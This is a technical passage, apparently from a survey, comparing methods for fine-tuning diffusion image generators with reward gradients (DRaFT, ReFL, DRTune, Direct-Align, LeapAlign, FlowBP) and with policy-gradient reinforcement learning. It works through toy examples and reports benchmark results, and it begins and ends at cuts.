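In the toy sampler with $a = -4$, the DRaFT-1 gradient predicts that lowering $\theta$ by 0.01 will raise $x_0$ by 0.0025. In fact, $x_0$ rises by 0.0375, because all four steps use the new $\theta$ and each later step doubles the changes made before it.

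In a real generator the transfer is less certain, because the network receives the noise level as an input and could in principle learn a correction that acts only at the end of sampling. But it has much the same task at every noise level, which is to estimate the clean image from a noisy one. A weight change that makes this estimate more colourful at low noise will probably do the same at high noise.

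Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the LoRA correction on and off during sampling. They first used the original weights for the early steps and applied the correction only in the last $M$ steps, with $M$ ranging from 2 to 50. The images changed substantially only when the correction was active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so the model had learned more than a final touch-up. They then applied the correction at the start and switched it off afterwards, and found that the early steps mattered too.

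Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar test on a model trained with AlignProp, switching the correction off for ten steps at a time. The early steps mostly affected the picture's content, and the late steps its fine detail. Both groups judged these tests by looking at sample images and reported no scores, so the evidence supports the general pattern but doesn't show precisely what each step contributes.

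Researchers disagree about whether last-step training can improve content as well as style. Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that short truncation may prevent semantic changes, and they saw none in their ReFL runs. But Clark and colleagues used DRaFT-LV to train a model on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, and it almost always drew the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly. The original model did so less than half the time.

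So a gradient from the last step can improve content, but indirectly, through weights that happen to be useful earlier in the chain. If the layout is wrong, this gradient contains no information about which early change would have fixed it.

### How many steps to differentiate

The DRaFT and AlignProp papers disagree about the best truncation length. Both report HPSv2 scores, which the table puts on the same scale:

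| Steps differentiated | Clark and colleagues | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2695 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.3467 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.3500 | – |
| 10 | 0.3431 | 0.314 |
| 30 | 0.3116 | – |
| Random, 0 to 50 | – | 0.330 |
| 50 | 0.3033 | collapsed |

Clark and colleagues concluded that one step gives the best reward for its compute, although five steps scored slightly higher. A rough count, which leaves out the decoder and the reward model, supports this conclusion. If a backward pass takes as much work as two network evaluations, an update takes about 52 evaluations per image for one step, 65 for five steps with checkpointing, and 200 for the full chain. Five steps therefore raised the score by 0.0033 with a quarter more computation. DRaFT-LV takes about 58 evaluations and raised it by twice as much. In their experiments with the aesthetic score, results worsened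 beyond ten steps.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite trend. Ten steps worked better than one, and random lengths worked better than either. The two sets of results directly contradict each other only on whether one step or ten is better, because Clark and colleagues did not test random lengths, and Prabhudesai and colleagues reported no fixed length between 10 and 50.

The generator is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since one group used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the other used the closely related 1.5. Both sampled with 50 DDIM steps and trained LoRA weights. In the AlignProp experiments, replacing DDIM with a sampler that adds noise at every step cut the score from 0.330 to 0.297, but Clark and colleagues saw little difference between the two samplers.

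Learning rate is a more likely factor, although its effect is hard to predict. AlignProp used a rate of 0.001, five times the rate in DRaFT's large runs. Its one-step model improved by only 0.017, compared with 0.077 for DRaFT-1, even though a higher rate would normally make one-step training faster. The rate may have suited random truncation better than one-step training.

The runs also differed in length and data. Clark and colleagues trained for 10,000 updates, with 16 images per update, on a large prompt set, while Prabhudesai and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on 2,400 prompts. If one-step training improves more slowly at first, a short run would disadvantage it. However, Clark and colleagues found that one-step training needed far fewer samples than training with the full gradient on a small set of animal prompts, though this is weak evidence about how one step compares with ten.

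None of these differences settles the matter, and a fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each truncation length. The AlignProp figure of 0.291 is not the limit of one-step training, since DRaFT-1 scored higher than the best AlignProp model. The two groups used different prompts, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain it. Both evaluated their models with the reward they trained on, so the table shows how well each method optimises that reward, not which pictures people would prefer.

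Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a human study with 500 responses per question. People preferred AlignProp to ReFL 71% of the time for image quality and 65% for agreement with the prompt. The two methods differ in the sampler they use, the image they score and the number of steps they differentiate through, so the study cannot isolate the effect of truncation length.

Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through five steps worked slightly better than through one, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that ten steps worked better than one. A handful of steps is therefore a reasonable default if memory allows, and DRaFT-LV is a good alternative if it doesn't.

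### Truncation in recent systems

Both forms of truncation remain in use. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the technical report on a family of image and video generators, describes using DRaFT-K with $K = 10$ in the final training stage of its image model. The reward is the estimated probability that a generated image would beat a real image for the same prompt. A penalty computed over the same ten steps discourages the model from moving far from its earlier version. The video method *Diffusion-DRF* also differentiates only the final steps of its 25-step chain, to save memory. Fine-tuning raised the generator's score from 52.99 to 55.38 on VBench-2.0, a benchmark separate from the training reward.

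Single-step ReFL uses little memory, so it suits very large models. *CRAFT* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) applied it to FLUX.2-klein, a generator with 9 billion parameters that needs only four sampling steps. The aim was personalisation, which means placing a particular person or object from a reference photograph in a new scene. Most methods for this learn from at least 150,000 pairs of reference photographs and finished scenes. *CRAFT* uses rewards instead, so it needed only 10,000 reference images and no finished scenes.

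CRAFT always computes the reward at step 2, in the middle of the chain, whereas ReFL picks a step at random. Park and colleagues chose step 2 because the original model's attention, the mechanism that relates parts of the new image to parts of the reference, best matched the subject there. CRAFT also runs the earlier steps on the frozen original model instead of the model being trained, as ReFL does. The overall score on XVerseBench, a personalisation benchmark, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Much of that gain depends on the design of the rewards, since the score reached only 73.1 with a reward for the subject's identity alone.

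*Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) also tests ReFL's random stopping point, in training a generator that uses few sampling steps. It compares choosing the training noise levels from a continuous range with stopping the sampler at a random step, as ReFL does. The advantage of random stopping is that the model trains only on the kinds of latent it will encounter when generating images. Random stopping did slightly better on a CLIP-based reward, while continuous sampling did slightly better on Inception Score, an older measure of image quality and variety.

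## Sending reward gradients to the early, noisy steps

Truncated gradients never reach the steps that fix a picture's layout, so truncation should do worst on a reward that depends on layout. Wu and colleagues tested this with a reward for mirror symmetry. For an image $I$, the generator has to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert I - \text{flip}(I)\rVert_1}{\text{std}(I)}$$

The numerator adds up the pixel differences between the image and its left-right reflection. The denominator, the standard deviation of the pixel values, discourages the generator from producing a solid block of colour, which would be perfectly symmetrical. A term for the CLIP similarity between image and prompt keeps the image relevant to the prompt.

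Wu and colleagues, who developed DRTune, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this reward and six others, in separate runs. Some methods need far more computation per update than others, so they gave every run the same budget of 2 hours on four A100 GPUs.

| Method | Steps that can receive a gradient | Mirror error (lower is better) | HPSv2.1 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL-10 | one of the last 10 | 0.751 | 39.18 |
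| ReFL-20 | one of the last 20 | 0.733 | 39.43 |
| DRaFT-LV | the last | 0.765 | 39.02 |
| DRaFT-10 | the last 10 | 0.725 | 37.62 |
| AlignProp | a random number, up to all 50 | 0.784 | 34.04 |
| DRTune | 5, spaced along the chain | 0.055 | 40.63 |

Only DRTune learned symmetry. ReFL and DRaFT sent no gradient to the first 30 steps, which explains their failure. AlignProp occasionally sends gradient to those steps, but it came last on both rewards. It hardly learned anything in the time allowed. On a reward for removing books from pictures, it ended at 0.93, while every other method got to 0.10 or below. Its updates are slow, and the shared learning rate was far below its usual one, so the test is weak evidence of how AlignProp performs at its own settings.

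DRTune's advantage was much smaller on the preference rewards. It led ReFL-20 by 1.2 points on HPSv2.1, and the two practically tied on PickScore, at 0.2492 and 0.2491. On the aesthetic predictor, DRTune averaged 10.36, above the top of the predictor's 1-to-10 scale, so a higher score in this test doesn't necessarily mean a better picture.

### DRTune: a stop-gradient on the network's input

A latent $x_i$ influences the next one in two ways. The sampler carries it over directly, and the network also reads it to predict the velocity. DRTune blocks derivatives along the route through the network:

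$$x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i\, v_\theta(\text{sg}(x_i), \sigma_i, c)$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient. The Jacobian of every step becomes the identity matrix, so there is no product left to explode, and the gradient is a plain sum over the set $A$ of steps chosen for training:

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta} \approx -\sum_{i \in A} h_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta}$$

Every trained step now receives the same signal, the derivative of the reward with respect to the image that the reward model scored. At an early step, this signal therefore reflects how the pixels of the scored image should change, but not how later steps would transform an early change. This is evidently enough for symmetry, probably because a latent has the same spatial arrangement as the image it becomes, and making the left side more like the right means much the same at every noise level.

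In a diffusion sampler, the direct route multiplies the latent by a coefficient instead of copying it. For DDIM the coefficient is $\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t$, and the product of the coefficients from step $t$ to the end of sampling is $1/\alpha_t$, so the gradient still grows as it travels back to the early steps. But this growth depends only on the noise schedule, not on the network.

The backward pass can also skip untrained steps, because it no longer has to pass through the network there. Each DRTune update trains $K$ equally spaced steps, starting from a random offset. Like ReFL, it stops the chain early at a random point and scores the one-step clean prediction. The best settings were a $K$ of one tenth of the chain and a stopping point within its last 40%. With 50 steps, $K$ is 5, and by the same rough count as before, an update takes about 55 network evaluations per image, compared with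 200 for the full gradient.

Wu and colleagues also added the stop-gradient to older methods. The gradient norm no longer rose sharply as they included more steps. Training through all 50 steps had failed completely before but now worked, and AlignProp needed about half as many iterations to reach a similar reward. They then used DRTune to train the larger Stable Diffusion XL on HPSv2.1. People preferred the tuned model to the original in 69% of comparisons, and to the commercial generator Midjourney v5.2 in 37%.

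How much the stop-gradient loses depends on the network. *StressDream* (2026), which steers video generators by adjusting their starting noise, relies on an earlier observation that a denoiser's Jacobian often behaves like a multiple of the identity, with a multiplier that varies from step to step. If that holds, the full and detached signals at each step point in the same direction and differ only in size. Size still matters when training weights, because all steps share the same weights and the steps with the largest signals dominate the summed gradient. The full gradient's sizes are not always better, though. *EasyTune* (2026), a paper on generating human motion, found that the product of Jacobians shrinks towards zero for early steps. The full gradient would then leave those steps almost untrained, and detaching the inputs would restore their contribution.

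The one-number sampler from the four-step example shows both errors. With every input detached, each step contributes −0.25, so the total is −1 regardless of what the later steps do. The true total is −3.75 when later steps amplify early changes ($a = -4$) and −0.47 when they damp them ($a = 2$). The detached gradient has the right sign in both cases.

### Direct-Align: known noise

A one-step prediction from an early latent is a blur, and a reward model cannot judge a blur reliably. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, get round this by adding the noise themselves. Their method, Direct-Align, starts with a finished image $x_0$ that the generator has made without gradients. It mixes in noise $\epsilon$ to reach any chosen level, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$. Since the program knows $\epsilon$, it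 can recover the image exactly:

$$x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

This alone would train nothing, because the network plays no part in it. Direct-Align therefore lets the network's prediction remove a small amount $\Delta\sigma$ of the noise and uses the known noise for the rest:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t} = x_0 + \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$$

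Substituting for $x_t$ gives the second form. An ordinary one-step prediction has the same error term with $\sigma_t$ in place of $\Delta\sigma$. At a noise level of $\sigma_t = 0.95$, a $\Delta\sigma$ of 0.025 makes the error 38 times smaller than that of the one-step prediction.

In the example images, Direct-Align recovered the coarse structure from a latent only 5% of the way through sampling, and from the 25% mark the recovered picture was almost indistinguishable from the original. Ordinary one-step predictions still had visible flaws much later. The comparison is a little flattering, since the known noise already contains the answer and the recovered picture would look good even if the network predicted badly. What the method really provides is a natural-looking image for the reward model to score while the gradient goes to an early step:

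$$\nabla_\theta r \approx -\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat{x}_0}$$

As in DRTune, this formula contains no Jacobian of a later step, so the network learns nothing about how later steps would respond. DRaFT-LV similarly uses re-noised copies, but only at the last noise level. Direct-Align adds noise to each image at several levels and sums the gradients, giving late steps less weight.

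The smaller weight is there to limit reward hacking. Shen and colleagues trained three versions of FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, one on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, one on the cleanest quarter, and one on the whole range. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked which of the three images looked most over-processed or lacking in detail. They picked the model trained only on the late, cleaner steps much more often, and training on the whole range did not solve the problem. This supports early-step training even when layout is not the aim, because late steps offer easy ways to raise a score, such as smoothing textures.

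The evidence that Direct-Align improves composition is weaker. On GenEval, a benchmark that automatically checks whether a picture has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, the original FLUX.1-dev scored 0.678 and Direct-Align 0.668. ReFL and DRaFT-LV fell further, to 0.656 and 0.636. Direct-Align scored higher than both on PickScore and ImageReward but slightly lower than both on HPSv2.1, the reward used in training. The large reported improvement in human ratings came only after Shen and colleagues combined Direct-Align with SRPO, a reward computed from the difference between two versions of the prompt.

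### LeapAlign: two leaps

LeapAlign, which Liang and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps part of the information that DRTune discards. It runs the whole sampling chain but backpropagates along a two-step shortcut:

1. Generate an image in 25 steps without gradients.
2. Pick two latents from the chain at random, an earlier one $x_k$ and a later one $x_j$.
3. Leap from $x_k$ to the noise level of $x_j$ in one large Euler step: $\hat{x}_j = x_k - (\sigma_k - \sigma_j)\,v_k$.
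4. Leap from $x_j$ to the finished image: $\hat{x}_0 = x_j - \sigma_j v_j$.
5. Score the real finished image $x_0$ and backpropagate through the two leaps.

Leaps this large miss their targets. In the one-number sampler with $a = -4$, a leap from the start to the midpoint lands on 3 instead of 4, and the leap from there to the end lands on 12 instead of 16. LeapAlign corrects each landing point with what Liang and colleagues call a latent connector:

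$$x_j = \hat{x}_j + \text{sg}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)$$

In the forward pass, $\hat{x}_j$ cancels and leaves the real latent. In the backward pass, the bracket is a constant, so the derivative is the leap's derivative. The program places another connector at $x_0$, so in the example the reward model scores 16, while the gradient flows through the leaps that landed on 3 and 12.

Two leaps give one nested term, and LeapAlign multiplies it by a discount $\gamma$:

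$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta} \approx -\sigma_j\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial\theta} - (\sigma_k - \sigma_j)\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\theta} + \gamma\,\sigma_j(\sigma_k - \sigma_j)\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\theta}$$

To apply the discount, the program feeds the network $\gamma x_j + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sg}(x_j)$, which equals $x_j$ but has a derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to $x_j$. Liang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.3$ for HPSv2.1 and $0.1$ for PickScore and HPSv3.

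For the one-number sampler, with leaps from the start to the midpoint and from there to the end, the estimates of $dx_0/d\theta$ are:

| Gradient | $a = -4$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs detached | −1 | −1 |
| LeapAlign, $\gamma = 0.3$ | −1.3 | −0.85 |
| LeapAlign, $\gamma = 1$ | −2 | −0.5 |
| Full gradient | −3.75 | −0.47 |

A single nested term is enough to distinguish an amplifying sampler from a damping one. It recovers a little over half of the true gradient when $a = -4$ and comes very close to it when $a = 2$. Discounting makes both estimates less accurate by moving them back towards −1, so its benefit has to come from stability, which this small example doesn't test.

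LeapAlign also gives more weight to shortcuts that resemble the real chain. It measures the average distance by which each leap misses, $d_j$ and $d_0$, and multiplies the loss by

$$\frac{1}{\max(d_j, \tau) + \max(d_0, \tau)}$$

with $\tau = 0.1$, so that pairs with tiny errors do not dominate.

The nested term contributed little to the final score. On FLUX.1-dev, LeapAlign reached 0.4092 on HPSv2.1 with the nested term at 0.3 and 0.4064 without it. DRTune, which also discards the nested gradient, reached 0.3882, so about seven eighths of LeapAlign's lead remains without the term. Even a version with a single leap beat DRTune and ReFL, and a third leap used more memory without improving the result. Liang and colleagues attribute LeapAlign's advantage to the leaps, the weighting, and scoring the finished image. The leaps also give early steps more influence. A leap from the start to the midpoint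 has weight 0.5, whereas an ordinary step in a chain of 25 equal steps has weight 0.04.

### FlowBP: a designed backward path

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues put these methods into a common framework, FlowBP. The program first runs the chain without gradients and caches every latent and velocity. It then builds a separate path for the backward pass. At a few active steps it evaluates the network again, this time with gradients, and everywhere else it reuses the cached velocities as constants. Memory depends on the number of active steps, whatever the length of the chain. Designing such a path involves four choices:

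- which image the reward model scores, the finished one or a prediction of it;
- which steps are active;
- how much weight each active step has in the sum;
- whether a nested term connects earlier steps to later ones, and how strongly.

| Method | Image scored | Active steps | Weights | Nested term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one-step prediction | one late step | size of the jump to the end | none |
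| DRTune | one-step prediction | several, spaced | step sizes, plus the final jump | none |
| LeapAlign | finished image | two | sizes of the leaps | discounted |
| FlowBP-Sparse | finished image | 3 or 4 | step sizes | none |
| FlowBP-Bridge | finished image | 3 to 5 | step sizes | adjustable |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | finished image | several per leap | from a fitted curve | discounted |

FlowBP-Sparse is close to DRTune. It adds up all the steps of the chain again, using recomputed velocities at the active steps and cached ones at the rest:

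$$x_0 = x_N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,\tilde{v}_i$$

The recomputed velocities have the same values as the cached ones, so the sum reproduces the finished image exactly without a connector. The gradient of this sum is DRTune's sum over active steps.

FlowBP-Bridge splits the chain at a step $j$ and lets the velocity there depend on the active steps before it, which adds one nested term:

$$\gamma\, h_j\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_j}\sum_{i \in A,\; i > j} h_i\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial\theta}$$

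The connection is weaker than LeapAlign's because $h_j$ is the size of one ordinary step rather than a leap. With all four steps active and a split at the midpoint, the one-number sampler gives −1.5 for $a = -4$ even at $\gamma = 1$, compared with −2 for LeapAlign. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 on FLUX.1-dev and found, as Liang and colleagues had, that an intermediate value worked best.

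FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps and makes them more accurate. LeapAlign assumes that the velocity stays constant during a leap, whereas FlowBP-Lagrange fits a polynomial through the velocities at several steps within the leap and integrates it, which gives each of those steps a weight. When Wang and colleagues trained with LeapAlign, the second leap sometimes landed far from the real image, and this coincided with a collapse of the reward. The reward gradient is computed at the real image, but the connector sends it back through a leap that ended somewhere else. With the fitted polynomial, the second leap stayed closer to the real image.

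Although all three variants can train any step, two of them rarely train early ones. FlowBP-Sparse and FlowBP-Bridge pick active steps with a probability proportional to $(N - i + 1)^\beta$, which favours late steps. For FLUX.1-dev, $N$ is 25 and $\beta$ is 4, so a single draw lands on one of the last five steps two thirds of the time, and on one of the first 13 only 4% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2-Klein-base, letting FlowBP-Lagrange start its leaps anywhere somewhat reduced stability, so Wang and colleagues barred it from starting in the noisiest part of the chain, which suggests that very early steps remain difficult to train.

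### Scoring the finished image or a prediction

Stopping early saves ReFL and DRTune about five network evaluations per image, if the stop falls at random among the last 11 of 25 steps, but it makes the score less reliable. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *ShortFT* that one-step predictions from early in the chain get noticeably different HPSv2 scores from the finished pictures.

To measure the effect on training, Wang and colleagues used FlowBP-Sparse's reconstruction to give the reward model the finished image in ReFL and DRTune, leaving each method's active steps and weights unchanged. On FLUX.1-dev, ReFL's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993 and DRTune's from 0.3920 to 0.4004. Both also improved on all four other metrics. LeapAlign scored 0.4063 in the same experiments, so the change closed about half of ReFL's gap to LeapAlign and somewhat more than half of DRTune's. Liang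 and colleagues ran the reverse test and found that LeapAlign did worse when the reward model scored the prediction.

For ReFL and DRTune, the finished image therefore looks like the better choice unless those few evaluations are hard to afford.

### Shorter chains and rewards for noisy latents

Another way to reach the early steps is to make the chain short enough to backpropagate the full gradient. ShortFT does this with a distilled generator, which has learned to reproduce a many-step generator's results in a few steps. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and replaced long stretches of its 50-step chain with large steps by Hyper-SD, a four-step version of the same model. The gradient then passes through the entire shortened chain, including the nested terms, without gradient checkpointing.

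The shortcuts are used only in training, and the fine-tuned model samples with its original chain. Hyper-SD does not reproduce fine detail exactly, so a model trained entirely on shortcuts would sample with a slightly different chain from the one it was trained on. Guo and colleagues reduce this mismatch by training in stages, restoring more of the original chain at each stage. They also train separate LoRA weights for different parts of the chain, reasoning that early steps depend more on the prompt and late steps more on what is already visible in the image. They report that ShortFT learned faster than DRTune, whose detached gradient they criticise as biased and unstable.

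If a reward model can score noisy latents, sampling does not have to reach the finished image. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) trains such a model for video. Each update to the generator draws a noise level from the whole range, samples down to just above it without gradients, takes one more step with gradients, and scores the resulting latent. The backward pass does not include the decoder, which matters for video because decoding uses so much memory. The paper covers the whole range mainly because training only late steps failed to improve the planning of motion, which happens early. The difficulty shifts to the reward model, which has to judge nearly shapeless latents, a task at which the critic of Clark and colleagues did poorly.

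### Benchmark comparisons

Liang et al. and Wang et al. both compared direct-gradient methods on FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2.1 as the training reward. The first two score columns show the gain over the original model on 400 unseen prompts. The GenEval column shows the percentage score itself, and the original model scored 63.3%.

| Method | HPSv2.1 gain, Liang and colleagues | HPSv2.1 gain, Wang and colleagues | GenEval, Wang and colleagues |
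|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 0.077 | 0.091 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.078 | 0.088 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | 0.080 | 0.090 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | 0.101 | 0.105 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | – | 0.107 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | – | 0.110 | 68.8 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | – | 0.112 | 69.9 |

The newest methods score highest, but the older ones achieve most of the same gain. Single-step ReFL achieves about four fifths of FlowBP's best HPSv2.1 gain. On the other four metrics, its gain is between 69% and 91% of the best, with the largest shortfall on prompt match. ReFL achieves 89% of the best HPSv2.1 gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 92% on FLUX.2-Klein-base, where it slightly outperforms LeapAlign.

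Early-step training should help most with composition, and the two papers disagree about how much it does. Liang and colleagues trained a separate set of models on 50,000 GenEval-style prompts, still with HPSv2.1 as the reward. The original model scored 65.4 on GenEval, DRTune 71.0 and LeapAlign 74.2. LeapAlign raised the share of pictures with objects in the requested positions from 19.5% to 30.3%, although DRTune was slightly better at counting. LeapAlign's GenEval score was lower when its leaps were restricted to the later half of the noise range. Because the method was otherwise the same, this is the most direct evidence in either paper that early steps matter for composition.

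When Wang and colleagues trained on general prompts instead, DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, beat DRTune, LeapAlign and FlowBP-Sparse on GenEval. The differences are small. GenEval uses about 2,200 images, so an overall score has a standard error of nearly one point, not counting variation between training runs. The safest conclusion is that last-step training can improve composition somewhat, and that early-step training adds more when the training prompts are about composition.

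Video results show more clearly how much it helps to backpropagate through more steps, at least near the end of the chain. In *Diffusion-DRF*, differentiating through only the last step gained 0.17 points on VBench-2.0, while two steps gained 1.37, three gained 2.06 and four gained 2.39. Nearly all the improvement needed more than one step, but the gains from adding steps shrank quickly after the second, and the difference between three and four was close to the variation between repeated runs.

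The rankings also depend on who implemented the baselines. Liang and colleagues wrote their own versions of DRaFT-LV and DRTune from published pseudocode and adapted ReFL's code to FLUX. Wang and colleagues implemented every baseline from the papers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liang and colleagues measured an HPSv2.1 gain of 0.054 for DRaFT-LV, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.094. Wang and colleagues trained for 250 updates instead of 200, but the discrepancy is several times larger than most of the gaps between methods. They also adjusted FlowBP's settings for each generator but used the same settings for each baseline throughout.

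Most of the metrics are similar to the training reward, because PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 were also trained on people's choices between images. A generator that exploits a bias these models share, such as one toward saturated colour or smooth skin, would score higher on all of them. GenEval is more independent because it checks for objects instead of predicting preferences, but it doesn't measure how good the picture looks. Neither paper includes a study in which people compared the pictures.

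## Reward gradients compared with policy-gradient reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning does not differentiate the reward, so it also works with rewards that have no useful derivative, but it usually needs many more images than direct gradients do. In published comparisons, the advantage of direct gradients ranges from about 25-fold to more than 200-fold, but these comparisons measure different things. In one closely controlled experiment, using the reward's derivative gave no advantage.

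### Two estimators of one derivative

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the distribution of images $x$ from a generator with weights $\theta$. Both approaches estimate how the average reward changes with $\theta$.

The pathwise estimator writes each image as a function of the weights and of noise that does not depend on them, $x = f_\theta(\epsilon)$. The derivative can then move inside the average, where the chain rule applies:

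$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla_\theta\, r(f_\theta(\epsilon))\big]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x)\right]$$

The policy gradient differentiates the probability of each image instead, using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \int r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\,dx$$
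$$= \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the average of the gradient estimate, because probabilities sum to 1 and so $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ averages to zero. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

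For a small example, let $x$ be a single number, normally distributed with mean $\theta = 1$ and variance 1, and let the reward be $x^2$. The average reward is $\theta^2 + 1$, so the true derivative is 2. Both estimators average 2, but individual samples scatter very differently:

| Estimator | Estimate from one sample | Variance | Samples for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | $2x$ | 4 | 100 |
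| Policy gradient | $x^2(x-1)$ | 30 | 750 |
| Policy gradient, mean reward as baseline | $(x^2-2)(x-1)$ | 18 | 450 |

A draw of $x = 3$, for instance, gives an estimate of 6 by the first formula and 18 by the second.

The gap widens as each sample contains more numbers. Suppose $x$ is a list of $d$ independent numbers, each with a separate mean equal to 1, and the reward is the sum of their squares. The pathwise estimate for the first mean is still $2x_1$, with a variance of 4. The policy gradient multiplies the total reward by the noise in $x_1$, so random variation in all the other numbers enters the estimate. Even with the baseline, its variance is $18 + 6(d-1)$, or about 98,000 for the 16,384 numbers of a Stable Diffusion latent. The ratio does not carry over to real generators, because real rewards are not sums of independent parts and a generator's weights affect the whole image. But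 this added variation is the basic reason policy gradients need so many images.

With a pass/fail reward, the policy gradient is the better estimator instead. Let the reward be 1 if $x$ exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the probability of passing, and its derivative is 0.242. The pathwise estimator returns zero for every sample because the reward is flat on both sides of the threshold. This estimate has zero variance but is wrong, because the derivative cannot be moved inside the average when the reward jumps. The policy gradient still averages 0.242, with a variance of 0.34, and about 600 samples reduce its standard error to 10% of the true value.

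A reward that checks whether a picture contains four apples has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a slight change to the pixels almost never changes the count. A direct-gradient method needs a differentiable substitute, such as an object detector's confidence.

If the pass/fail reward rises smoothly but steeply, as $\operatorname{sigmoid}(100(x-2))$ does, the pathwise estimator is correct again, but its variance is about 4, compared with about 0.34 for the policy gradient. The variance is high because a few samples near the threshold have very large derivatives and the rest have almost none. A long sampling chain can also cause high variance, even with a smooth reward, because an exploding product of Jacobians makes the score a very steep function of the weights.

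### Policy gradients through the denoising steps

A deterministic sampler makes no random choices after it has drawn the starting noise, so its steps have no probabilities to adjust. Policy-gradient methods therefore add fresh noise at each step during training:

$$x_{i-1} = \mu_i + s_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The network determines the mean $\mu_i$, and $s_i$ is the size of the added noise. Each step now has a Gaussian probability, and the log-probability of the whole chain is the sum over its steps. DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues published in 2023, applies the policy gradient to this sum. For an Euler step with noise added, where $\mu_i = x_i - h_i v_i$, the estimate from one image is

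$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{A\,\epsilon_i}{s_i}$$

The advantage $A$ is the reward minus a baseline. (Practical samplers adjust the coefficients so that the added noise does not change the distribution of images.)

This is the full reward gradient with $A\epsilon_i/s_i$ in place of $g_{i-1}$, the reward's derivative at the latent $x_{i-1}$. Direct gradients move the network's prediction in the direction that raises the reward. Policy gradients move it towards the noise the sampler happened to add if the image turned out better than average, and away from that noise if it turned out worse. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that close to half of these individual step updates may work against the reward, so only their average is reliable.

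Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, brought this approach to flow matching. Both use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from language-model training. The sampler makes several images for the same prompt, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Each image's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. MixGRPO reduces computation by mixing noisy and deterministic steps in one chain.

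### The case for policy gradients

The reward can be anything that returns a number, such as an object counter, a program that reads text in an image, or a person.

A policy gradient also needs no backward pass through the decoder or the reward model, which matters more as reward models grow. ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes scaling a reward model from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters, larger than many generators, and reports that larger reward models judged images better. Differentiating such a model's score takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring alone, and more memory. This is still feasible with a reward model of several billion parameters. *Kandinsky 5.0* was fine-tuned with DRaFT-K using a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

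Policy gradients also need no special treatment for early steps, because each step has its own term in the sum and no term contains a Jacobian that could explode. For a smooth reward, the average of $A\epsilon_i/s_i$ over the added noise equals the average of $g_{i-1}$. The basic policy gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the full gradient for the noisy sampler, including the nested terms, which it never computes. Truncation and DRTune's stop-gradients make the reward gradient biased. Practical policy-gradient methods also introduce some bias, because they reuse images for several updates and clip the changes.

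However, a policy gradient needs at least as much computation in the generator as a reward gradient. By the same rough count as before, a policy gradient that trains all 50 steps takes about 200 network evaluations per image, with 50 for sampling and three more at each step for a forward and a backward pass. This equals the count for the full reward gradient with checkpointing and is almost four times the count for DRaFT-1.

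### Reported speed-ups

Four comparisons come from papers that introduced a direct-gradient method.

| Methods | Generator and training reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT, DDPO | Stable Diffusion 1.4, aesthetic score | DRaFT more than 200 times faster |
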